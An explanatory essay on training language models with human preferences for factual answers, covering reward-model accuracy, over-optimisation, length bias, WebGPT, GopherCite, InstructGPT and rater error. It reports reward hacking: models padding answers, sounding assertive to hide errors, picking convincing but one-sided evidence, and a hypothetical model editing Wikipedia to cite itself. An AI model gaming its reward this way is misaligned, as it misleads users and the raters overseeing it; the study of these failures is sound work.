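When an answer gets a single score, its true claims can make up for a false one. Suppose, as a simplification, that raters in effect give an answer 0.4 points for each useful true claim and subtract 1.6 for a false claim that they notice. A lively answer about thunder with seven true claims and the false one about lightning gets 2.8 − 1.6, or 1.2. A dull answer with three true claims and no errors also gets 1.2, so raters choose each answer half the time, and a well-trained reward model scores them equally.

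Best-of-n then doesn't favor either answer. Reinforcement learning leaves their relative odds unchanged, so if the imitation-trained model wrote the lively answer nine times as often as the dull one, the optimal new model does too. DPO gives the same result if the comparisons between the two answers split evenly.

Suppose half the raters miss the false claim. They score the lively answer 2.8 and the other 1.2, so they choose the lively one 83% of the time. Across all the raters it wins about 67% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it about 0.7 points higher. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the other answer by about 30. Training therefore makes the false claim far more common, even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices correctly.

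The same problem arises within a single answer. In WebGPT's reinforcement learning, the reward model scored each answer only once, after it was finished. Every sentence in a high-scoring answer therefore gets credit, including any false ones.

A reward model can still learn about individual claims, because it reads the whole text. If raters consistently marked down a certain kind of error, enough comparisons would reveal the pattern. But learning this way is slow, because one verdict between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while a pair of biographies like those Min and colleagues studied contains at least 50 claims, each of which may be true or false.

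### How accurate the score becomes

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the rater's preferred answer the higher score. Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept another 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's parameter count raised it by about 0.4. A comparison took a rater about ten minutes on average, so if the trend held, gaining another 1.8 points would have taken about 2,700 more hours of rating.

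Nakano and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. A group predicts a rater's verdict better than one person does, because some individual mistakes cancel out. If each rater gives the more popular verdict with probability q, two raters agree on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, so 73% agreement implies that q is about 0.84. A panel large enough to always identify the popular verdict would therefore match a single rater about 84% of the time, or somewhat less if some pairs are harder than others. This is also the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting a single rater's verdicts.

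A reward model trained on WebGPT's comparisons can be much worse than one person at predicting human verdicts. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama got 61.5% of held-out verdicts right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

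These accuracies measure agreement with human preferences, not whether the preferred answers were true. More data can bring a reward model closer to the majority preference, which reduces the effect of random rater error but keeps any mistake that most raters make.

### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how much a model can gain from an imperfect reward model before the gains reverse. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to varied instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the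 answers had improved.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

In these formulas, α describes roughly how fast the answers improve at first, and β, which earlier meant the strength of the penalty, now describes roughly how soon the decline sets in. Both depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. The table shows the curve for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, in standard deviations of the gold score.

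| Answers sampled (n) | Divergence in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, sampling 60,000 answers works hardly better than sampling 64, and worse than sampling 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000 and found that it still agreed with the results. Their curves on WebGPT's task looked similar.

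Part of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting on noise. If a reward model's score equals the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance, only half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise would slow the improvement but never reverse it, provided that both quality and error are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training. For example, a reward model whose training examples all suggest that longer answers are better will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

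Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak and weakened the decline. The KL penalty only stopped training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also drifted much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, which fits the WebGPT results. Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning on their largest model at about 12 nats, and raters preferred its answers to those of the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. Answers from best-of-64, at 3.2 nats, were preferred 68% of the time. They suggest this may be partly because their reward model was trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on similar answers.

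Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help, because each new reward model learns from answers the current model writes. Gao and colleagues calculate that, for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β·d·ln k to the final gold score, under simplifying assumptions they did not test.

The measurement did not include factuality. The gold model was itself a reward model from earlier work on human feedback, so it would probably have given higher scores to answers with false claims that raters tend to like. Gao and colleagues say their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Answers could therefore start to become less accurate well before the gold score falls.

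DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these results don't show which formula is right. This study did not measure factuality separately either.

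The newest work asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the possible gain that grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats. The intuition comes from a simple selection problem. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't do more than identify the best of those. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of m random answers grows only as the square root of ln m. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

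Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score when the labels were accurate, and about 95% or more when random noise had changed a third of them. In practice, the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one invites over-optimisation. The theory gives this rate of growth but not the limit for a particular dataset. Aouad and colleagues did not measure factuality, and they leave tests with human raters to future work.

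### Length bias

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 7B by reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences, including about 19,600 of WebGPT's comparisons. On the WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its reward score rose by 0.82 points. They then sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. The average gain within a band was only 0.02 points, so about 98% of the improvement in score came from longer answers. On StackExchange questions, where answers were already close to the length limit, the figure was about 47%.

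They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to 156 tokens long. A simulated panel of judges, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitation-trained model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the real reward model. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this preference. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the imitation-trained model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it to the model's ordinary answer only 48% of the time, even though these longest answers were longer on average than those from the model trained on the length rule. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

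The comparisons themselves had only a modest bias toward length. Always choosing the longer answer predicted 55.7% of the WebGPT verdicts. But the reward model learned little from most comparisons, and its confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including many that were wrong. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to its training. The table gives their results for WebGPT, including the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question.

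| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens per answer after training | Preferred to standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| Equal numbers of longer and shorter winners | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Trained only on low-confidence comparisons | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Extra pairs with an answer to another question as the loser | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |

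Balancing the lengths removed the correlation but left a reward model barely better than chance. Adding mismatched answers worked best here. It halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, and the resulting answers were 40% shorter and about as well liked by the judges. But no fix worked on all three datasets. On the StackExchange questions, balancing lengths gave the best combination of shorter and preferred answers. Penalties for length during reinforcement learning often stopped the model from improving its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction in DPO did not solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

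Singhal and colleagues measured scores and simulated preferences, not factuality. Longer answers are not necessarily less accurate, since the extra sentences could all be true. But in the FLAME experiments, training on helpfulness preferences added more false claims than true ones to the biographies, though a bias towards length may not have been the cause.

A 2025 fix scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* trained a small scorer on 19,000 rated answers, each paired with a reference. The researchers used it for reinforcement learning on ELI5 and two other sets of open-ended questions. For comparison, they trained a second model with a general reward model about 20 times the scorer's size, whose scores often rose with answer length. GPT-4 rated the answers of the two 3-billion-parameter models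 almost equally overall, at 3.98 and 3.99 out of 5. On ELI5 alone, the model trained with the general reward model led by 4.29 to 4.09. Human evaluators found its answers too long and wordy, which had probably inflated GPT-4's ratings.

GPT-4's single rating combined factuality with other qualities, so the study can't show whether the shorter answers were more accurate. This kind of scorer also needs a reference answer for every training question. For ELI5, the reference is a Reddit reply, and if that reply repeats a misconception, an answer that corrects it may score lower than one that agrees with it.

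## What happened when models were trained on human preferences to give factual answers?

Three projects from 2021 and 2022 tried this method on factual questions. OpenAI's WebGPT answered ELI5 questions using a web browser and listed the passages it relied on. DeepMind's GopherCite attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT had no sources beyond what users included in their requests. Each project trained models by imitation and then on human comparisons, so one can ask what the comparisons added.

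### WebGPT's browser

A language model can only read and write text, so Nakano and colleagues built it a text-based browser. At each step the model receives a written summary containing the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions it has left. It replies with one command, which can be to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The browser carries out the command and writes a new summary. The model has no other memory, so it loses anything it read but didn't quote.

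In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. It searched for the topic, opened a page about birds, quoted a sentence about crows giving gifts to humans and went back to the search results to look for more.

The model can't invent a quotation, because the browser records the text it types only if that text appears on the current page, ignoring capital letters and spacing. The model stops browsing on its own or when it reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotations. It then gets a new prompt with the question and the quotations, and writes its answer from these. It can also mark a question as nonsense or controversial instead of answering it.

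Because the questions came from Reddit, the model could have found and copied the original replies. The browser therefore hid results from Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site. It also blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or its reference answer.

Nakano and colleagues paid 56 freelance contractors for 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, nearly all on ELI5 questions. The demonstrators used a graphical version of the browser. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about ten, so the contractors spent roughly 1,550 hours on demonstrations and 3,600 hours, about 70% of the paid time, on comparing answers.

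The raters checked whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues didn't require them to research the facts independently, which would have been difficult and subjective. The comparisons therefore measured how well sources supported the claims, with some allowance for how trustworthy the sources were.

### What WebGPT achieved

The largest WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people shouldn't be expected to beat them, though they add that it might by being more consistent. On factual accuracy alone, the model did about as well as the demonstrators, so its lead in overall usefulness probably came mostly from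 other qualities.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit replies 69% of the time. The best model of Krishna and colleagues had managed 23%, though with far less computing power. The researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers and asked newly hired raters to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them. Nakano and colleagues still considered this the less meaningful comparison. Without references, even a rater with a search engine often lacks the expertise to check an answer. Raters could also often have guessed from the style which answer was WebGPT's. Many Reddit replies were low-effort, and people post on ELI5 to get original, simple explanations, which the raters weren't asked to look for.

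Human comparisons helped most when used for best-of-n, whose answers beat the imitation-trained model's 68% of the time, against 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Best-of-n suits an unpredictable web because the model can visit many more websites and judge the results afterwards. Nakano and colleagues had first seen a larger advantage for reinforcement learning, but part of it came from a weak starting point, and careful tuning of the imitation stage alone closed much of the gap.

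Even so, getting the same improvement from more demonstrations would have been hard. On the reward model's scale, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation-trained model's score by about 0.13 points, so a gain of 0.75 would take nearly six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations, if the trend held that far.

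On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you for doing it on purpose. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3.

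The comparison isn't perfectly even, because people scored WebGPT while an automatic measure scored GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues also shortened WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty, and these counted as true. Neither problem is large enough to explain the result. Nakano and colleagues credit the improvement to the model's incentive to use reliable sources, which came from Bing's filtering and their instructions. But all the WebGPT models in this test used both the browser and best-of-n, so the test can't separate how much search, imitation and preferences each contributed to the 75%.

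On TriviaQA, search helped even without training on preferences. GPT-3, fine-tuned on a few hundred of the questions, answered 58.7% correctly on its own and 69.5% when it could read the output of a WebGPT model trained by imitation. TriviaQA tests short answers, and nobody ran an equivalent test for paragraphs. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT also made fewer subtle errors than GPT-3 in long answers, but they didn't test this directly because raters had trouble spotting such errors. Most of the mistakes they saw came from paraphrasing or combining the quoted material badly.

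### GopherCite's quotations

Menick and colleagues wanted raters to be able to judge an answer without reading a whole web page. GopherCite therefore writes each answer as a single string containing a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it, each in a different kind of bracket. For example, an answer about Scooby-Doo consists of the claim that he is a Great Dane, the title of an article about the series and a sentence from the article that mentions his breed.

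The brackets let a program separate the parts and mark where a quotation begins. From that point, constrained sampling allows only text that continues a passage in the source. If the page contains "Thunder follows lightning" and the model has quoted "Thunder follows", it can continue with "lightning" but not with "rain". The largest model learned from imitation to quote exactly about 75% of the time, and constrained sampling makes the remaining quotations exact.

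Since the claim comes first in the string, the model settles on an answer and then picks the quotation. Its probability for the pair is

P(answer, quotation) = P(answer) × P(quotation given the answer)

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the retrieved documents. This makes it possible to score an answer without its quotation, or to have the model find a quotation for a claim that somebody else wrote. It also means that the quotation may be a justification added afterwards. Menick and colleagues say that they make no attempt to guarantee that it reveals why the model made the claim.

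GopherCite searches less actively than WebGPT. It sends the user's question to Google unchanged and reads up to about 4,000 tokens of the returned pages. In the full system, the model writes many candidate answers, each based on one of the top pages, and a reward model picks the one to show.

Menick and colleagues collected training data in a loop, starting with about 5,000 of Gopher's own answers that raters had approved. They trained the model on these for only 60 steps, slightly less than one pass through the data, to teach it the format while changing it as little as possible. New models then wrote answers, raters judged them, and the team trained the next models on those judgments. They went through the loop four times on short questions and twice more on ELI5. This gave them 33,242 rated pairs for training the reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, compared with GopherCite's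 280 billion.

Before choosing between two answers, raters judged whether each was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if its quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The table gives the share of answers that were both, on 115 short questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries with answers in Wikipedia, and on 121 questions from ELI5.

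| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |
| Dataset's own answer and evidence | 83.5% | – |

The samples are small, with 90% confidence intervals of ±6 to 8 points, so the 80% on short questions is hard to distinguish from the 83.5% for the dataset's own answers. The nine-point lead of reinforcement learning on ELI5 could also be partly due to chance. The gap between one answer and best-of-n is too wide to be due to chance.

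On ELI5, the imitation-trained model did worse than a simple alternative that Menick and colleagues tested, in which Gopher wrote an answer from search results and a program found the passage that shared the most wording with it. The alternative scored 42.1%, compared with 36.4% for the imitation-trained model's single answers. Learning to produce quotations in the right format evidently didn't teach the model to choose good ones. The preference stage improved its choices much more, although the imitation stage had also used human judgments, since it trained on answers that raters had approved.

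Reinforcement learning helped less on the short questions when combined with best-of-n. Menick and colleagues suggest that it made the sampled answers more alike, so best-of-n had less to choose from, and that its training used more ELI5 questions. On ELI5, the reinforcement-trained model's answers became less plausible as the number of samples grew, which looks like over-optimisation.

Raters still slightly preferred the human answers overall. They chose GopherCite over the dataset's answer 49.5% of the time on short questions, and over the top Reddit reply 42.9% of the time on ELI5. These Reddit replies were better than average because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top reply included a link. GopherCite's answers were shorter, and raters' choices often depended on an answer's structure. One rater said it was sometimes hard to choose between two answers that gave much the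 same information in different words.

When the system can decline questions on which its reward model gives low scores, the shares of good answers rise to about 90% and 80%.

### Supported claims that are false

Menick and colleagues then ran the system on TruthfulQA and had people judge the same answers twice. In the first round, raters saw the quotation and judged whether the answer was plausible and supported. In the second, they saw the answer without the quotation, along with the test's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and informative.

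| Model | Plausible and supported | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite (imitation, best-of-16) | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Although 59.3% of the answers were judged plausible and supported, only 22.4% were true, so at least 36.9% were plausible and supported but false. GopherCite was also less truthful than Gopher, the model it came from. It nearly always gave a definite answer, whereas Gopher more often gave uninformative answers, which the test can count as true.

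In some of its errors, GopherCite presented a slogan or fiction as fact. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an article that mentions the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, citing the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true but marked them as supported anyway. The instructions had told them to reject answers they knew to be false, but the problem hadn't come up before because the training data contained no cases like these.

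Clearer instructions might fix the slogans, but a deeper problem is that GopherCite has to quote something. Hardly anybody writes an article to say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so GopherCite can quote a company slogan for the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one. It can do well when a debunking article exists. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, it said all of it and quoted an article on the myth that we use only 10%.

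WebGPT gave true and informative answers 54% of the time, compared with 22.2% for GopherCite, though the two teams used different models and raters. The gap is likely due in part to how they handled sources. WebGPT's raters scored how trustworthy each source was, and its model could search again if the first results were poor. GopherCite used whatever Google returned for the original question, and Menick and colleagues say they did nothing to filter out untrustworthy pages.

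### The case for and against references

Both teams collected references mainly to help their raters, who can judge whether a source supports an answer much more easily than whether the answer is true. Readers can also follow up the sources, and WebGPT's developers could inspect the searches that led to an answer.

A reference shows raters only the evidence that the model chose. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the quotation has no reason to mark the answer down. GopherCite's reward model also received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so that it would judge from what raters had seen.

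Best-of-n makes this problem worse. Suppose 2% of a model's candidate answers rest on a persuasive but misleading page. A user who gets one random answer has a 2% chance of seeing such an answer, but the chance that at least one of 64 independent candidates is misleading is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If the reward model scores misleading answers above the others, the user will see one about 73% of the time. When good evidence is rare, best-of-n also raises the chance that at least one candidate includes it, which helps if the reward model scores that candidate highest. This is probably why best-of-n improved both systems so much. Whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the reward model, and the raters it learned from, can tell good evidence from convincing evidence.

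Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of one-sided selection of evidence. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, so somebody who asked why a false belief was true would tend to get evidence in its favor. The researchers expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. A more capable model that could fill in web forms might even edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit, and reinforcement learning would reward this. WebGPT could only send searches and follow links, and they considered the risk from it very low.

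References can also mislead readers who don't check them. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, and people already tend to trust automated systems too much. Readers may believe a claim that none of the references support because the answer cites several sources.

Some true claims are hard to support by quotation. No single passage shows that no American president was ever an AI researcher, because a reader would have to check every president's occupation. GopherCite could attach only one quotation to an answer, so it couldn't combine evidence from several sources or explain how a conclusion followed from the evidence. A list of approved sources wouldn't solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject.

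Both papers suggest debate as a remedy, though neither team tried it. In a debate, a second model looks for evidence against the answer and shows it to the rater. In the example above, that model could point to the failed replications.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT was a general assistant, and questions of fact were a small part of its training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for about 13,000 requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers. For about 33,000 more, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to guide reinforcement learning, mixing in some ordinary pretraining text so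 that InstructGPT wouldn't lose other abilities.

At the largest size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large.

The researchers measured factuality in two ways. The first used requests that come with their own text, such as a passage to summarise, where the answer should contain only information from that text. Raters marked whether an answer made something up. This measures faithfulness to the text, so a true addition could count against the model. The second was TruthfulQA, on which answers had to be both true and informative. OpenAI's January 2022 post about the project, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives results for all three kinds of model, averaged over three sizes.

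| Model | Answers with invented content | True and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Imitation only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| Imitation, then preferences (InstructGPT) | 17.2% | 41.3% |

People usually summarize the first column by saying that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues put the rates at 21% and 41%, but they don't explain why their figure for InstructGPT is higher than the 17.2% in the post. By either figure, the model trained only by imitation did much better, and preference training more than doubled its rate of invented content. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 came from demonstrations, and preference training undid part of it.

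The instructions to raters may explain the extra invented content. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A summary that adds some background can look more helpful than one that keeps strictly to the text, particularly to a rater who doesn't check it against the text line by line. A reward model trained on such choices would give additions higher scores. Nobody tested whether the difference in instructions caused the extra invented content. The imitation-trained model may also have written shorter answers, which have less room for invention.

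The second column shows the opposite pattern. Imitation didn't improve on GPT-3, but preference training doubled the share of true and informative answers. InstructGPT had no browser, so it probably improved by choosing better among claims from its pretraining and fine-tuning data, as Rafailov and colleagues would expect. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, and the gain was a couple of points smaller on questions that Lin and colleagues hadn't selected for GPT-3's mistakes.

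The model also learned some bad habits from the preferences. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began by saying there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect the raters rewarded hedging in general. The model also accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain come out of its altered state, and mentioned only at the end that no hard scientific evidence supports such theories. Ouyang and colleagues think the model hadn't learned to reject false premises because few training questions contained them.

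### Where preferences helped

The three projects used different measures, so their results can't be added up. But each lets readers compare imitation alone with imitation followed by optimisation against a reward model.

| System | What people judged | Imitation alone | With preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Overall quality, as preference over imitation alone | 50% (by definition) | 68% |
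| GopherCite | Plausible and supported answers on ELI5 | 36.4% | 66.9% |
| InstructGPT | Invented content in tasks with a given text (lower is better) | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| InstructGPT | True and informative short answers | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Training on preferences improved on imitation alone in three of the four rows. The gain was largest for GopherCite, whose raters judged the same quality that the test measured and could see the quotation. Results got worse in the row where the raters' priorities in training differed from those in the test. This fits the view that training with a reward model improves whatever raters notice and care about, and may worsen the rest. Three projects aren't enough to prove this, because they also differ in model, task and optimisation method.

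Only the TruthfulQA results measure truth directly, and they are mixed. InstructGPT's score doubled with preference training. GopherCite, which was optimised to support its answers with evidence, did no better than the prompted model it started from. WebGPT did far better than GPT-3, but Nakano and colleagues didn't report a score for its imitation-trained version. InstructGPT could answer a question about Red Bull from common sense, whereas GopherCite had to find a quotation. The requirement to cite a source may therefore have hurt GopherCite on these questions, even though it made the raters' work easier.

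TruthfulQA consists of short questions chosen because people hold false beliefs about them, so scores on it don't show how accurate a paragraph about jellyfish or thunder is. For long answers, the projects measured overall preference, support or which of two answers seemed more accurate. None of them broke long answers into claims and counted how many were true. Training on preferences clearly made people like the long answers more and, in GopherCite's case, made the answers better supported. It's reasonable to expect that better support also made them somewhat more accurate, since most web pages that Google ranks highly for ordinary questions are probably right about most things, but none of the projects measured how large that effect was.

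### From raters to checkable rewards

The systems of 2025 and 2026 still search, read and then answer, but they also learn from the verifiable rewards that Khan and Bhuyan describe. WebGPT came close to using such rewards in 2021. One in ten of its reinforcement learning questions came from TriviaQA, which has known answers, but Nakano and colleagues scored its answers to them with the reward model, as they did for all the other questions.

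Suppose a training question asks in which year the first transatlantic telegraph cable was completed. A program gives one point for 1858 and nothing for any other year, however authoritative the page that the agent quotes. This reward removes the incentive to quote convincing but wrong sources, which worried Nakano and colleagues. Because a program does the scoring, developers can also apply it to as many questions as they can collect.

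However, such a reward does not depend on the evidence. An agent that remembers 1858 from pretraining is rewarded even if its search found nothing useful and the page it cites is about something else. GopherCite's raters would have marked an answer with such an irrelevant quotation as unsupported. An agent trained only in this way is not rewarded for citing the source it used, or one that supports its answer, so a developer who wants good citations has to reward them separately.

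WebGPT's raters checked long answers by hand, but researchers have since used programs instead. For example, a small scorer compared each training answer on ELI5 with a reference, and Luo and colleagues rewrote training answers after a program checked them against evidence from the web.

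## How often do human raters miss errors in long answers, and why?

Preference training can only discourage the errors that raters notice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an answer makes four false claims and a rater has a 30% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the rater misses all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). With a 15% chance of catching each claim, the rater misses all four 52% of the time and scores the answer as if everything in it were true.

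To measure how many errors real raters miss, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. They can check the answers more carefully themselves, or use questions whose correct answers they already have.

### How much a factual error lowers a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 texts that summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, promises a chatbot can't keep, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of information in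 the request (unfaithfulness) and self-contradiction.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. The weight for each kind of error is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and unfaithfulness lowered it by much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were also the rarest, so this result doesn't mean that raters are indifferent to errors such as harmful content.

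The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters care little about truth or that they didn't notice the errors. The regression can't fully separate these explanations, because its record of errors also came from crowdworkers. If those workers missed some errors, the regression counts some inaccurate texts as accurate, which makes errors appear to lower scores less than they do. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores learns little about truth.

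Raters also had trouble judging factuality separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written in reply to a different request. Raters gave these a lower rating than the text beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' first impression of a text influences how they judge each kind of error.

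### Confident writing hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style. One was to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more were to use simple or complex language. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts that each group marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

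| Style requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Unfaithfulness, crowdworkers | Unfaithfulness, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

If the researchers were right, the crowdworkers caught at most 21% of the texts that contained factual errors in the models' usual style, 57% in a cautious style and 9% in an assertive style. The cautious texts did contain fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

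These percentages understate what one rater catches, because Hosking and colleagues took the majority of four ratings for each text. If raters worked independently, never flagged an accurate text and found all errors equally hard to spot, the results imply that a single rater caught about 30% of the faulty texts in the usual style and about 18% of the assertive ones, close to the invented figures above.

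The researchers' sample had only about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. They also knew what they were testing and don't claim to have been strictly unbiased. But the gap between them and the crowdworkers is too large for sample size or bias to explain.

Assertive texts also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests that training on preferences could make a model sound surer without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer tentative evidence for this. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Cohere fine-tuned Command using preference scores but not reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

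### Checking takes time and knowledge

Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair of texts they checked for errors, and median pay came to over £13 an hour. The typical pair therefore took less than three minutes, and workers had to check both texts for seven kinds of error (the researchers had dropped the three rarest). Raters who judged ELI5 answers for Krishna and colleagues took about two minutes per pair. At that speed, raters would have 2.4 seconds per claim for a pair of biographies with 50 claims in total.

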